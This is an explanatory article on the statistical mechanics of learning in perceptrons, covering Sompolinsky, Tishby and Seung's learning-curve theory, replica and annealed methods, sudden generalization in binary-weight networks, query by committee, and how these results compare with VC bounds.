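# Haim Sompolinsky's statistical mechanics of learning and generalization

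## Learning curves and the physics used to predict them

A neural network learns from examples when a training procedure adjusts its weights, the strengths of its connections, until its outputs match the correct answers on a set of sample inputs. Predicting how often the trained network will be wrong on new inputs is harder than checking its outputs on those samples. The average error on new inputs is the *generalization error*, and the graph of this error against the number of training examples, P, is the *learning curve*.

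Haim Sompolinsky, a physicist and theoretical neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, worked with Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung between 1990 and 1992 to derive learning curves for simple networks. They used the statistical mechanics of disordered systems, which developed around the study of spin glasses, magnets in which the forces between atoms vary at random from pair to pair. Physicists can predict a few bulk quantities of such a material without solving for every atom, which nobody can do. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, explain how the same methods apply to learning. The weights take the place of the fluctuating atoms, and the training examples take the place of the random forces, which stay fixed as the atoms fluctuate.

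### Teacher and student

The simplest network to treat this way is the *perceptron*, which has a single layer. It multiplies each of the N components of an input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. The weights form a vector w perpendicular to a flat boundary through the origin, and the output is +1 for inputs on the side w points to. Changing only the length of w doesn't affect the output, so theorists fix the length at √N.

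In the *teacher–student* setup, errors are measured against a second perceptron, the teacher, which has fixed weights w* and labels P random inputs. The student is trained on these inputs and labels without access to w*. Because the student has the same architecture as the teacher, some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher's rule perfectly, which makes the rule *realizable*. A rule is *unrealizable* if no setting of the student's weights reproduces it, as can happen when the teacher is a more complicated network.

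The standard calculation draws every input component independently, with mean zero and variance one, so that no direction in input space is special. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, calls this a worst case in a certain sense, because the labels carry all the information about the rule and no gap between clusters of inputs reveals the boundary. Real data usually have some such structure, so a curve calculated for structureless inputs describes that model and is at best a rough guide to what happens with data such as photographs.

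Suppose training has produced some student w. Its generalization error depends on a single number, the *overlap* R = w·w*/N, which is the cosine of the angle θ between the two weight vectors. To see why, take a new input and look only at its projection onto the plane that contains w and w*, since the rest of the input affects neither network's sum. In a large network this projection points in a random direction. Each network's boundary cuts the plane along a line, and the two lines cross at the angle θ. Student and teacher disagree exactly when the projection lands in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines, and these wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π. So

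ε(R) = θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a geometric argument of this kind. Biehl also derives the same result algebraically, using the fact that for large N the two weighted sums become Gaussian variables with correlation R.

The error is 0.5, the same as guessing, when the vectors are perpendicular (R = 0), and it falls to 0 when they coincide (R = 1). It remains substantial even at high overlap. An overlap of 0.5 gives an error of one in three, 0.9 gives about 14%, and getting down to 1% takes an overlap of roughly 0.9995. The error depends on the N separate weights only through R, which physicists call an order parameter. The next step is to find the R that training produces.

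### Training as a Gibbs distribution

That would seem to depend on the training algorithm. The physicists' way round this is to describe the outcome of training as a probability distribution over all possible students. Let E(w) be the training error, counted here as the number of the P examples that student w gets wrong. In the *Gibbs distribution* each student has probability

p(w) = exp(−E(w)/T) / Z,

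where Z, the *partition function*, is the sum (for continuous weights, the integral) of exp(−E(w)/T) over all students, and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula for a physical system in thermal equilibrium, with training error in the role of energy.

The temperature T sets how much randomness training allows and does not refer to physical heat. At T = 1, one extra mistake divides a student's probability by about 2.7, while at T = 10 it lowers the probability by only about 10%. As T goes to zero, only the students with the fewest mistakes have any probability, and they are all equally likely. As T goes to infinity, the examples have no effect on the probabilities.

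There are two arguments for describing training with the Gibbs distribution. The first is practical, since some procedures that change the weights at random, and accept or reject each change according to its effect on the error, settle into this distribution if they run long enough. The second comes from statistics. *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, a forerunner of the joint papers, derives the distribution from the requirement that minimizing a sum of errors over independent examples be equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the data. Neither argument covers every algorithm. A procedure that gets stuck before reaching equilibrium can end up with a different error from the one the theory predicts.

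A student close to the teacher usually makes fewer mistakes than one far away, but there are vastly more students far away, and the distribution depends on both. *Entropy* is the logarithm of the number of students at a given overlap, or of their volume if the weights are continuous. If each weight can only be +1 or −1 and N = 100, about 10²⁹ students have R = 0, which means they differ from the teacher in 50 weights. About 1.7 × 10¹³ have R = 0.8, differing in 10 weights, and only an exact copy of the teacher has R = 1. For continuous weights of fixed length, the students at overlap R form a sphere whose radius is proportional to √(1−R²), so for large N their volume shrinks roughly as (1−R²) to the power N/2. The entropy per weight is then s(R) = ½ ln(1−R²), up to a constant, and falls without limit as R approaches 1. With ±1 weights, it falls from ln 2 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1.

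Now put the two effects together. A student at overlap R should make about Pε(R) mistakes on P random examples. If one uses this expected number in place of the actual one, the total probability of all students at overlap R is proportional to

exp[N s(R) − Pε(R)/T].

Multiplying the exponent by −T gives Pε(R) − TN s(R), energy minus temperature times entropy, which is the *free energy* at overlap R. (The free energy of the whole system is −T ln Z.) In a large network the exponent is large, so almost any student drawn from the distribution has an overlap close to the one with the lowest free energy. Its generalization error then follows from the arccosine formula. Replacing the actual number of mistakes with the expected number is safe only at high temperature, but energy and entropy compete at every temperature above zero.

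### Why examples must keep pace with weights

The entropy term in that exponent is proportional to N, the number of weights, and the energy term to P, the number of examples. If P stays fixed while N grows, the entropy term dominates and the typical student stays near R = 0. For continuous weights and few examples, the same approximation gives R ≈ P/(πTN), so a network with a million weights still performs close to chance after a thousand examples. If P grows faster than N, the energy term dominates and the error in a very large network drops to zero immediately. A nontrivial learning curve appears only when P and N grow together at a fixed ratio, the load α = P/N.

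Counting bits gives much the same result for ±1 weights. Identifying one teacher among 2ᴺ takes N bits, and each yes/no label supplies at most one. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, argue that for networks in general, P should scale as the number of independently adjustable weights for the error to fall by an amount that stays finite in a large network. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, add that experimenters often talk in these terms already, asking how a network performs with half, twice or ten times as many examples as parameters.

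The choice of training examples is also random, so two training sets of the same size give different energies to the same student. The theory therefore averages over students for a given training set, and then over training sets. The average over students comes first because the examples stay fixed while the weights vary. In large systems, quantities such as the overlap usually vary little from one random training set to the next, so a single training run should give a value close to the average. Physicists call such quantities self-averaging. For a quantity that varied more, the average might not describe any actual training set well.

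The partition function Z itself has a misleading average, because each example multiplies a student's contribution to Z by another random factor, and the mean of a product of many random factors can be far from its typical value. Lucibello and Malatesta illustrate this with an exercise on the product of N independent random numbers between 1 and 2. The mean of the product is 1.5ᴺ, while a typical product is close to 1.47ᴺ. For N = 1,000, the mean is about 200 million times the typical value, because a few rare, very large products dominate it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and avoids this problem, so the quantity to average over training sets is ln Z. That average is hard to compute, so physicists either use the replica method or settle for the simpler annealed approximation.

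### The worst-case alternative

Computer scientists answered the same question differently, using a theory developed by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The theory measures the richness of a class of networks by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For a perceptron with N weights and a boundary through the origin, d = N. Suppose training minimizes the number of mistakes on P examples. Then, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, the generalization error is at most of order d/P when the rule is realizable, and in the general case it exceeds the best error any network in the class could achieve by at most order √(d/P). As Haussler and colleagues stress, these *VC bounds* hold for any input distribution and any target rule, and no bound that general can be essentially tighter, since for every class some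 input distribution makes the error about that large. This generality makes them uninformative when P is smaller than d. The statistical-mechanics calculation assumes a particular input distribution and is meant to give the typical error rather than an upper bound.

### From Gardner to the three joint papers

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced the idea of applying statistical mechanics to a network's weights. In 1988 she asked how many random patterns a network can store. She held the patterns fixed and calculated the volume of all weight settings that classify every one of them correctly. The network reaches capacity when the typical volume shrinks to zero, which for a perceptron with N continuous weights happens at 2N patterns. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, called the work one of the most exciting recent developments in the field and rederived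 it without the replica method. This gave some reassurance about the replica method, which lacked a proof.

Gardner's storage problem has no learning curve because its labels are random. With no rule to learn, a network that has stored every pattern still does no better than chance on a new one. Generalization becomes possible when a teacher supplies the labels. Sompolinsky did not originate this teacher–student scenario. In lecture slides, the physicist Florent Krzakala credits it to Carnevali and Patarnello (1987); Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989); and Gardner and Derrida (1989). *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) had already used replicas to study a perceptron learning from a reference perceptron's noisy examples, including how thermal noise improves generalization.

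Sompolinsky took up the problem with David Hansel in *Learning from Examples in a Single-Layer Neural Network* (1990), which considered a network that classifies inputs by how many components they share with a set of prototypes. They found that the error falls as a power of 1/P when the number of examples, P, is large, and traced this to the absence of a gap in the possible values of the error. There are always students only slightly worse than the best one, and it takes more and more examples to rule them out. Hansel and Sompolinsky also showed that it is important to tolerate some mistakes on the training examples.

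The three joint papers followed quickly, written by researchers at the Hebrew University, AT&T Bell Laboratories and Harvard. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung published the earliest, *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, in *Physical Review Letters* in September 1990. It set out the theory for layered networks at finite temperature and showed that the generalization error eventually falls as 1/P when the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights, but can jump to zero when the weights are discrete.

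Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991) presented the next paper, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, to computer scientists at the 1991 Conference on Computational Learning Theory (COLT), where VC theory was the standard framework. They analyzed two perceptrons with discrete weights, using only two simplified versions of the theory, the high-temperature limit and the annealed approximation. Their simulations agreed with the calculations quantitatively at high temperature but only qualitatively at low temperature. They also proposed a general classification of learning curves for realizable rules and warned that the annealed approximation generally fails for unrealizable ones.

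The full account is a 36-page paper published in *Physical Review A* in 1992. In it, Seung and colleagues added the replica calculation and used it to check the simpler approximations, which were very accurate for perceptrons learning realizable rules. Their classification of learning curves for multilayer networks assumes, without proof, that the approximations also work well there. For unrealizable rules, which the paper also treats at length, the approximations generally get the shape of the curve wrong. Raising the temperature does not always raise the generalization error for these rules, so some randomness in training can help.

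Machine-learning theorists mostly used VC-style analysis instead of statistical mechanics. In *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, Martin and Mahoney (2017) recount that researchers soon turned to support vector machines, classifiers that suited VC-style analysis, and that most theorists kept using this approach even after deep networks revived the field.

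## Computing the average generalization error

Seung and colleagues calculate learning curves in three ways, which differ in how they treat the random choice of training examples. In the high-temperature limit, the choice does not matter. The annealed approximation averages over it in a way that is easier to calculate but inexact, and the replica method is meant to give the exact average. All three start from the same teacher, student and input distribution, and the error is calculated from the overlap R that each gives at load α = P/N, where N is the number of weights.

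### The high-temperature limit

The free energy in the previous section used the expected number of mistakes, Pε(R), where a real training set has an actual number. For a single student the two differ by about √P. There are exponentially many students, though, and some have much luckier training scores than others, so the differences that could matter are nearer √(PN). The Gibbs distribution divides them by T. If P grows in proportion to NT, so that the rescaled load a = P/(NT) stays fixed, they change the exponent by about N√(a/T), while energy and entropy contribute terms of order N. At a high enough temperature the differences drop out, and finding R means minimizing

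aε(R) − s(R).

The error formula and the entropy together give the whole learning curve as a function of a. This limit requires a huge number of examples, and Biehl sums it up as "Almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples". At T = 100, reaching a = 10 takes 1,000 examples for every weight.

For a perceptron with continuous weights, s(R) = ½ ln(1−R²) up to a constant, so the quantity to minimize is

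(a/π) arccos(R) − ½ ln(1−R²).

Its derivative is zero when R/√(1−R²) = a/π, which gives

R = a/√(a² + π²).

With no examples, the student is perpendicular to the teacher. At a = 1, the overlap is 0.30 and the error is about 0.40, barely better than guessing. The error falls to 0.18 at a = 5 and 0.097 at a = 10, and approaches 1/a for large a. Learning here is gradual, and halving the error eventually takes twice as many examples.

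A similar law holds for all *smooth* networks, those with continuous weights and outputs that vary smoothly with them. Near the best setting of the weights, the error rises as the square of the distance from it. A standard result of statistical physics, the equipartition theorem, then says that each of the N independent directions in weight space adds T/2 to the average energy, however steep or shallow the error is in that direction. The energy above the minimum is P times the excess error, so

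ε − ε_min = NT/(2P) = 1/(2a),

where ε_min is the lowest error the network can reach. The perceptron's yes/no output makes it an exception. Its error grows in direct proportion to the angle from the teacher, each direction adds T instead of T/2, and the law becomes 1/a. This derivation relies on high temperature, but the inverse law that Sompolinsky and colleagues found for smooth networks also holds at finite temperature.

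In the high-temperature limit, there are so many examples per weight that the error rate on the training set equals the error rate on new inputs, so overfitting cannot occur. The results also depend on temperature and load only through their ratio. Biehl notes that the limit therefore gives the right form of the perceptron's learning curve at large loads, but cannot give the correct prefactor or show how the curve depends on temperature.

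### The annealed approximation

The annealed approximation works at any temperature. It replaces ⟨ln Z⟩, the average of the logarithm of the partition function over training sets, with ln⟨Z⟩, which is much easier to compute. A student with error ε gets a random example wrong with probability ε, and that example then multiplies the student's contribution to Z by exp(−1/T). Otherwise the factor is 1. The average factor is therefore 1 − (1−e^(−1/T))ε, and because the examples are independent, P of them contribute its P-th power. The overlap is the one that minimizes

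−α ln[1 − (1−e^(−1/T)) ε(R)] − s(R).

When T is large, 1−e^(−1/T) is close to 1/T and the expression reduces to the high-temperature one, so the approximation becomes exact in that limit. At T = 0 the first term is −α ln(1−ε), and for the continuous perceptron the error approaches 1/α.

At lower temperatures ⟨Z⟩ is misleading because it averages over all possible training sets, and those on which students happen to make few mistakes contribute most. Mathematically, this treats the examples as variables that adjust along with the weights to reach a state of low energy. In real training the examples stay fixed and only the weights can change. Physicists call this fixed randomness *quenched*, after metal cooled too fast for its atoms to rearrange.

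For a student that gets 20% of new inputs wrong at T = 1, the annealed calculation gives a training error of only about 8%. Some gap between the two rates is expected, because training fits the weights to the examples. But part of this gap is a distortion, because the annealed calculation also fits the examples to the weights, which no training procedure does.

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithm, so the annealed free energy is a lower bound on the true one. But this bound does not imply anything about R or the error calculated from it.

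Physicists still use the approximation because it can be applied to networks for which the exact average is very hard to compute. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) applies it to two-layer networks whose output combines the responses of many hidden units. The paper numerically minimizes the annealed free energy for students with fewer hidden units than the teacher, the same number, or more, including students with at least as many hidden units as inputs. Students with fewer hidden units than the teacher cannot reproduce its rule exactly, and Seung and colleagues found the approximation least reliable for such unrealizable rules.

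### The replica method

For small n, Zⁿ = exp(n ln Z) is approximately 1 + n ln Z. Averaging and rearranging gives an identity that avoids the logarithm:

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0.

Nobody can average the 0.01th power of Z directly, but Zⁿ has a simple meaning when n is a whole number. For example, Z³ is the partition function of three students trained separately on the same examples. These copies are called *replicas*. One computes ⟨Zⁿ⟩ for whole n, writes the answer as a formula in n, and then lets n go to zero in the formula, a step that lacked a proof.

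To average over one example, we present the same random input to the teacher and all n replicas. In a large network their weighted sums are Gaussian variables, so only the correlations between them matter. These are the overlap of each replica with the teacher, R, and the overlap of each pair of replicas, q. Averaging removes the individual examples but leaves the replicas coupled through q, because they all learned from the same training set. The annealed approximation is the case n = 1, where q doesn't appear because there are no pairs of replicas.

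The overlap q measures how strongly a training set constrains the student. It is close to 1 if two students trained independently on the same examples end up nearly identical, and close to 0 if the examples barely constrain them.

In general, each pair of replicas could have a different overlap. The simplest assumption, *replica symmetry*, is that every replica has the same R and every pair has the same q. Then n appears in the formula as an ordinary number, and one looks for the R and q at which the result is stationary, meaning that small changes in them leave it unchanged to first order. This point need not be a minimum, because the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2, is negative when n is between 0 and 1, which can turn a minimum into a maximum.

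The continuous perceptron at zero temperature shows what comes out. With a realizable rule, the students left at T = 0 are exactly those that classify every example correctly, and together they form the *version space*. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, give the logarithm of its volume, per weight, as

s = ½ ln(1−q) + ½q + 2α ∫Dx H(γx) ln H(γx),

with γ = √(q/(1−q)). Here H(y) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds y, and ∫Dx is an average over such a variable x. One overlap is enough, because a randomly chosen teacher is itself a typical member of the version space, so R = q. The last term gives the effect of the labels. If q were 0 it would equal −α ln 2, and each label would halve the version space. As q approaches 1, students agree about most inputs and a typical label rules out very few of them.

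Solving for q at large α gives an error of about 0.625/α. The annealed approximation gives 1/α, which has the right power of α but a prefactor 60% too high. At α = 10, before either curve has quite reached its limiting form, the errors are 6.2% for the replica method and 8.9% for the annealed approximation. *Query by Committee* also tests the replica curve by simulating a student that starts from a weight vector that fits all the examples and moves at random within the version space. The resulting errors match the curve.

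Seung and colleagues judge the two simple methods favorably for realizable rules, which is fair for the shape of the curve. The replica result is still better for estimating how many examples would bring the error down to 1%.

Replica symmetry can also fail. Suppose the good students form many separate clusters, and every path between clusters passes through students that make many more mistakes. Two students from the same cluster then overlap more than two from different clusters, so a single q can't describe every pair. In this situation, called a *spin-glass phase*, a more elaborate calculation known as replica symmetry breaking allows several values of q. A training procedure that makes small random changes can stay in one cluster for a very long time, and where it ends up depends on where it started.

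The continuous perceptron with a realizable rule avoids this at zero temperature. Each example confines the student to one side of a flat boundary in weight space, so the students that satisfy every example form one connected region. With an unrealizable rule and enough examples, no student satisfies them all. Different students can do about equally well while failing on different examples, and Seung and colleagues found that such rules can have spin-glass phases.

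### Rules the student cannot reproduce

A teacher perceptron with more inputs than the student is a simple example of an unrealizable rule. *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Sporre, 1995) showed that the extra inputs have the same effect as adding Gaussian noise to the training data. The student never receives those inputs, so their contribution to the teacher's sum is effectively random for the student.

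Sporre's networks have ±1 weights, but continuous weights make the learning curve easier to follow. Suppose the teacher has 25% more inputs than the student. The inputs they share then account for 80% of the variance of the teacher's sum. If R is the student's overlap with the shared part of the teacher, the correlation between the two sums is √0.8 R, or about 0.894R, and the error is

ε(R) = arccos(0.894R)/π.

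Even a student that matches the shared part perfectly makes about 14.8% errors. Minimizing aε(R) − s(R) with this formula gives the curve at high temperature:

| Rescaled load a | Error, realizable rule | Error, teacher with 25% more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.20 |
| very large | approaches 0 as 1/a | approaches 0.148, with excess 1/(2a) |

The two students have similar errors at first, because each still has most of the rule to learn. Later the second student's error levels off toward a floor, and its excess over that floor is half the realizable student's error at the same load. The unseen inputs blur the teacher's boundary, so near the best weights the error rises as the square of the distance from them, as in a smooth network.

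The annealed approximation gets worse as the temperature falls. At T = 0 it gives this student a training error of exactly zero at every load, because it counts only training sets that the student happens to fit perfectly. Such sets become exponentially rare as P grows, and on a typical large training set every student gets at least about 15% of the labels wrong. The distortion is milder for a realizable rule, where the training error at T = 0 really is zero.

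Both simple methods also predict that this student's error always rises with temperature. In the high-temperature formula, raising T with P and N fixed lowers a, which always increases the error. In the exact theory, the error can fall as the temperature rises. At low temperature, training favors the students that make the fewest mistakes on the training examples, and when the labels are noisy, some of these students score well by chance. A little randomness spreads the probability over more students and reduces the effect of chance, but too much discards real information about the rule, so the best temperature can be above zero. Seung and colleagues take this as a sign that the quenched randomness of the examples is important in learning unrealizable rules.

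Sporre found that the error of a perceptron with ±1 weights still drops suddenly if the noise is low. After the drop, the error remains above the best achievable level, and with more noise the drop disappears. Sporre repeated the analysis with the replica method, using both replica symmetry and one step of symmetry breaking.

### Choosing the examples

All these curves are for random examples. Learning a realizable rule from them is slow because a random example shrinks the version space very little once the error is small. The information in a label is the amount by which it reduces the logarithm of the version space's volume. For a perceptron with a small error ε, the replica formula gives about 2.3ε bits per random example. At 1% error, a new example yields about 0.023 bits, because the student can already predict nearly every label.

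This also explains the 1/α law. The logarithm of the volume, per weight, is roughly ln ε. If each example lowers it by an amount proportional to ε, then ε falls as 1/α. If each example lowered it by a fixed amount, ε would fall exponentially.

In *Query by Committee*, Sompolinsky, Seung and Manfred Opper proposed a way to get that fixed amount. They train an even number of students on the same examples, drawing each student at random from the version space, and then look for an input that half of the students classify as +1 and half as −1. They get its label from the teacher, add the example to the training set and retrain. A large committee divides almost evenly only when the input splits the version space nearly in half, so as the committee grows, the information from each label approaches one bit.

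The paper begins with a guessing game in which the teacher is a hidden number between 0 and 1, and each label indicates whether a chosen input lies above or below it. After P random inputs, the student's average error is 2/(3(P+2)). If each input is instead the midpoint of the remaining interval, the interval halves every time. After ten of these inputs, the average error is about 0.0003, which would take 2,046 random inputs to reach.

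For perceptrons the replica calculation is harder, because each query depends on all the earlier ones. "Query by Committee" makes it tractable with a further assumption about how students from different stages of training overlap. In this calculation, the information per query settles at a constant I above zero, and the error then falls as exp(−αI), where α is again queries per weight. The formula gives about 0.75 bits per query for a committee of two. At small α the two-member committee does hardly better than random examples, and even at fairly large α committees of different sizes perform almost identically.

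The method reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of inputs. As the students improve, they disagree less often, so the time to find a useful query grows in proportion to 1/ε. With two students at 1% error, it takes about 100 random inputs to find one on which they disagree. This is worthwhile if inputs are plentiful and each label requires, say, an expert's time. *Query by Committee* also discusses an alternative by Kinzel and Ruján, which constructs inputs perpendicular to the student's weight vector. This alternative finds queries much faster and does only slightly worse at moderate loads, but it appears to be less general.

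The paper left open whether the exponential law extends beyond its two toy models. Freund, Seung and colleagues partly answered this in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992) by proving that if a two-member committee's information gain stays above some positive bound, its prediction error falls exponentially with the number of queries. They also showed that the error falls exponentially for classifiers that apply a threshold to a smooth function.

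## Sudden learning and the comparison with worst-case bounds

With continuous weights and a realizable rule, a perceptron's error falls gradually, because there are students at every distance from the teacher, however small. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the nearest wrong student differs from the teacher in one weight. Its overlap with the teacher is 1 − 2/N, where N is the number of weights, and the arccosine formula gives an error of about 0.64/√N. For N = 100, one wrong weight therefore produces an error of 6.4%. Physicists call this network the Ising perceptron, after a model of magnetism in which each atom has two states. Its error jumps from a high value to zero.

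### Why near misses disappear first

With N = 100 and P = 100 random examples, a student with error ε gets every example right with probability (1−ε)¹⁰⁰. Multiplying this by the number of students with that error gives the expected number that fit every example.

| Wrong weights | Error | Number of students | Chance that each survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 100 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
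| 10 | 20% | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,900 |
| 25 | 33% | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 600,000 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.08 |

The students that nearly match the teacher have probably all been eliminated, while those that get a third of new inputs wrong survive in large numbers because there were so many of them to begin with. These counts are averages over training sets, and a typical set leaves fewer survivors. After 150 examples, the expected total number of wrong survivors is only about 0.3, so at least 70% of training sets leave only the teacher.

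The effect gets sharper as N grows. If a small fraction δ of a student's weights is wrong, its error is about (2/π)√δ, while the logarithm of the number of such students, per weight, is only about δ ln(1/δ) + δ. For small enough δ, the error is much larger than this logarithm, so at any fixed load α = P/N the examples rule out all wrong students close enough to the teacher. At a load of 1, the wrong students that still fit the examples in a large network all have errors of at least about 8.5%, so they cannot approach the teacher gradually.

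Gardner and Derrida (1989), Györgyi (1990) and Sompolinsky's group all found this transition using the methods of statistical physics. Baum and Lyuu (1991) acknowledge these results in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* and rigorously prove that the transition happens.

### Where the jump occurs

At high temperature, the relevant quantity is the rescaled load a = P/(NT), and the student's overlap R minimizes aε(R) − s(R). Only the entropy differs from the continuous case. If f = (1+R)/2 is the fraction of the student's weights that match the teacher's, then

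s(R) = −f ln f − (1−f) ln(1−f).

The perfect student, R = 1, is always a local minimum, because moving slightly away from it raises the error term faster than the entropy. At small a, a typical student ends up in a deeper minimum at lower overlap. Biehl gives two critical values of a. At the first, a ≈ 1.69, the two minima are equally deep, and above it perfect generalization is the stable state. The poor state remains *metastable*, meaning a local minimum that is no longer the lowest, until it disappears at the second, a ≈ 2.08. Its error is about 30% at the first value and about 19% at the second.

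At zero temperature the thresholds are values of the load P/N, so they are not directly comparable with the other pair. The replica method predicts that once the load exceeds 1.245, no student except the teacher fits a typical training set. Haussler and colleagues report that exhaustive computer enumeration for networks of up to 32 weights is consistent with this prediction. At N = 32, the enumeration covers about 4.3 billion students.

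The value 1.448, which goes back to Gardner and Derrida, is an upper bound on the same zero-temperature transition. It comes from the expected number of wrong survivors, as in the table. Baum and Lyuu's first proof, for inputs with ±1 components, needed a load of 2.0821, although their numerical results suggested that 1.5 was enough. (The match with the high-temperature value of 2.08 is a coincidence, since the proof does not involve temperature.) *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin, 1992) lowered the proven bound to 1.44797. It also showed that at or below this load the expected number of wrong survivors grows exponentially with N, so this method cannot lower the bound further.

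If the replica prediction is right, then between 1.245 and 1.448 most training sets leave no wrong student, but rare sets leave so many that the average number of wrong students is enormous. This same distortion makes the annealed approximation inexact.

### Fitting students that training cannot find

We can't infer how long training takes from either pair of thresholds. In the metastable range, if a procedure that changes a few weights at a time starts in the poor state, it has to pass through students of higher free energy to reach the teacher. This barrier grows in proportion to N, so the expected time to cross it grows exponentially with N. Biehl mentions hysteresis in simulations of such training, where the outcome at a given load depends on the network's previous state.

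Learning is even harder at low temperatures. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that for intermediate numbers of examples the perfect state coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, which has many poor places to get stuck instead of one. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, describe the zero-temperature landscape as a golf course. Below a load of about 1.25, exponentially many students fit all the examples, but a typical one is isolated, differing from the others in a finite fraction of its weights. Standard Monte Carlo sampling from the Gibbs distribution gets trapped in the exponentially many local minima of the training error.

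Some algorithms nevertheless find fitting students efficiently. Zecchina and Perrupato's explanation is that a tiny minority of fitting students sit in dense clusters, which attract many local algorithms and also generalize well. A calculation that weights every fitting student equally misses these clusters because isolated fitting students are far more numerous. The clusters seem to break apart at a load of about 1.1, and Zecchina and Perrupato report a conjecture that learning above this load is hard even for clever algorithms. The conjecture comes from a replica calculation, but if it holds, the Gibbs distribution at zero temperature poorly describes what practical algorithms find in this network.

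Another option is to drop the requirement that the student fit every example. *On Learning Perceptrons with Binary Weights* (Golea and Marchand, 1993) studies an algorithm that, for uniformly random inputs and no threshold, reduces to the clipped Hebb rule. This rule multiplies each training input by its label, adds up the results, and keeps only the sign of each component. It takes one pass through the data and cannot get trapped in metastable states. In a large network, each weight is wrong with probability H(√(2α/π)), where H is the Gaussian tail probability used earlier. The student still misclassifies about 27% of inputs at a load of 1.448, and about 5% at a load of 10. The error falls exponentially, with no jump. The sudden transition is therefore a property of students that fit all the examples, and a fast algorithm without that requirement can have a smooth learning curve.

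### Turning the physics into a bound

Computer scientists kept asking whether the physicists' learning curves could be made rigorous and whether they gave anything that VC theory did not. Haussler and colleagues, including Seung and Tishby, set out to answer both questions in a 1994 paper, with a journal version in 1996. In the paper, they thank Sompolinsky for discussions.

Their argument starts from the standard result that, for a finite class of students, the probability that any student with error above ε survives P examples is at most the sum of those students' individual survival probabilities. The usual next step treats all of them as having error exactly ε, which gives a bound of 2ᴺ(1−ε)ᴾ for the Ising perceptron. This bound is loose because most students have errors near 50% and are eliminated much faster than students with error ε would be.

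Haussler and colleagues instead sort the students into shells of equal error and give each shell its own survival probability. If s(ε) is the logarithm of the number of students at error ε, per weight, the expected number of survivors there is about

exp{N[s(ε) + α ln(1−ε)]}.

The expected number of survivors vanishes as N grows wherever the curve −α ln(1−ε) lies above the entropy curve s(ε). The value of ε at their rightmost crossing is therefore an upper bound on the error of every student that fits the examples, and tracking this crossing as α increases gives the bound's learning curve. For the Ising perceptron, s(ε) has a single hump, and the crossing starts low on its right-hand side. As α increases, the crossing moves left over the top of the hump until the curves separate at α = 1.448 and the bound drops from about 25% to zero.

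More complicated entropy curves can produce several drops. A hump has no effect if the examples needed to eliminate a larger hump at higher error have already eliminated it. Haussler and colleagues call this shadowing. They also construct artificial classes that show these behaviors, which proves that the bound is essentially the best possible from the entropy curve alone.

The derivation uses the same average over training sets as the annealed approximation, but as an upper bound instead of an estimate of typical behavior. The bound is valid even when the estimate is badly wrong, because the probability that at least one bad student survives can't exceed the expected number that do.

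### N examples or N^1.5

For the same network, the cruder count gives an error of at most about (N ln 2)/P, and the VC bound also scales as N/P. Such a bound guarantees a perfect student only when it falls below the smallest possible nonzero error, 0.64/√N, which takes on the order of N^1.5 examples. For N = 10,000, the cruder count requires about 1.1 million examples, while the 1.448 threshold corresponds to roughly 14,500.

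The gap is even larger in a second example. Each student outputs 1 only when every variable in a chosen subset of the N yes/no variables equals 1, and the teacher always outputs 1. About half the variables are 0 in a uniformly random input, and because the teacher still outputs 1, each example rules out every student that uses any of those variables. About log₂N examples, or 20 for a million variables, leave only the teacher, while the VC bound requires on the order of N. A bound that holds for every teacher must also cover slower cases, such as a teacher that always outputs 0, for which the error bound with the same students and inputs falls roughly as (ln α)/α, with α = P/log₂N.

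None of this contradicts VC theory, whose bounds are upper limits and remain true. What the examples refute is the impression that real learning curves must follow the same 1/P or 1/√P form as the bounds. Haussler and colleagues also point to experiments on handwritten digits and characters, in which networks sometimes generalized well from considerably fewer examples than they had weights. If the VC dimension is about equal to the number of weights, VC bounds are uninformative there. (Modern deep networks are usually in this position.)

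Those experiments do not settle which theory is better, though. The networks learned by backpropagation, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error and does not necessarily find the student with the fewest mistakes. Vapnik conjectured that backpropagation reaches only a limited part of the set of possible networks, making the effective dimension much smaller than the VC dimension. His conjecture attributes the good results to the algorithm, while in the statistical-mechanics account the input distribution can be enough to explain them, and both explanations could be true.

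### How much of this is proved, and how usable is it?

The tighter bound requires knowing s(ε). Unlike the VC dimension, which depends only on the class of networks, s(ε) also depends on the input distribution and often on the teacher, which the student is supposed to discover. Haussler and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and leave open whether the entropy could be estimated from data. I think this is the most serious limitation for anyone who wants a guarantee about a particular trained network, but it matters much less for explaining why a certain kind of learning curve occurs.

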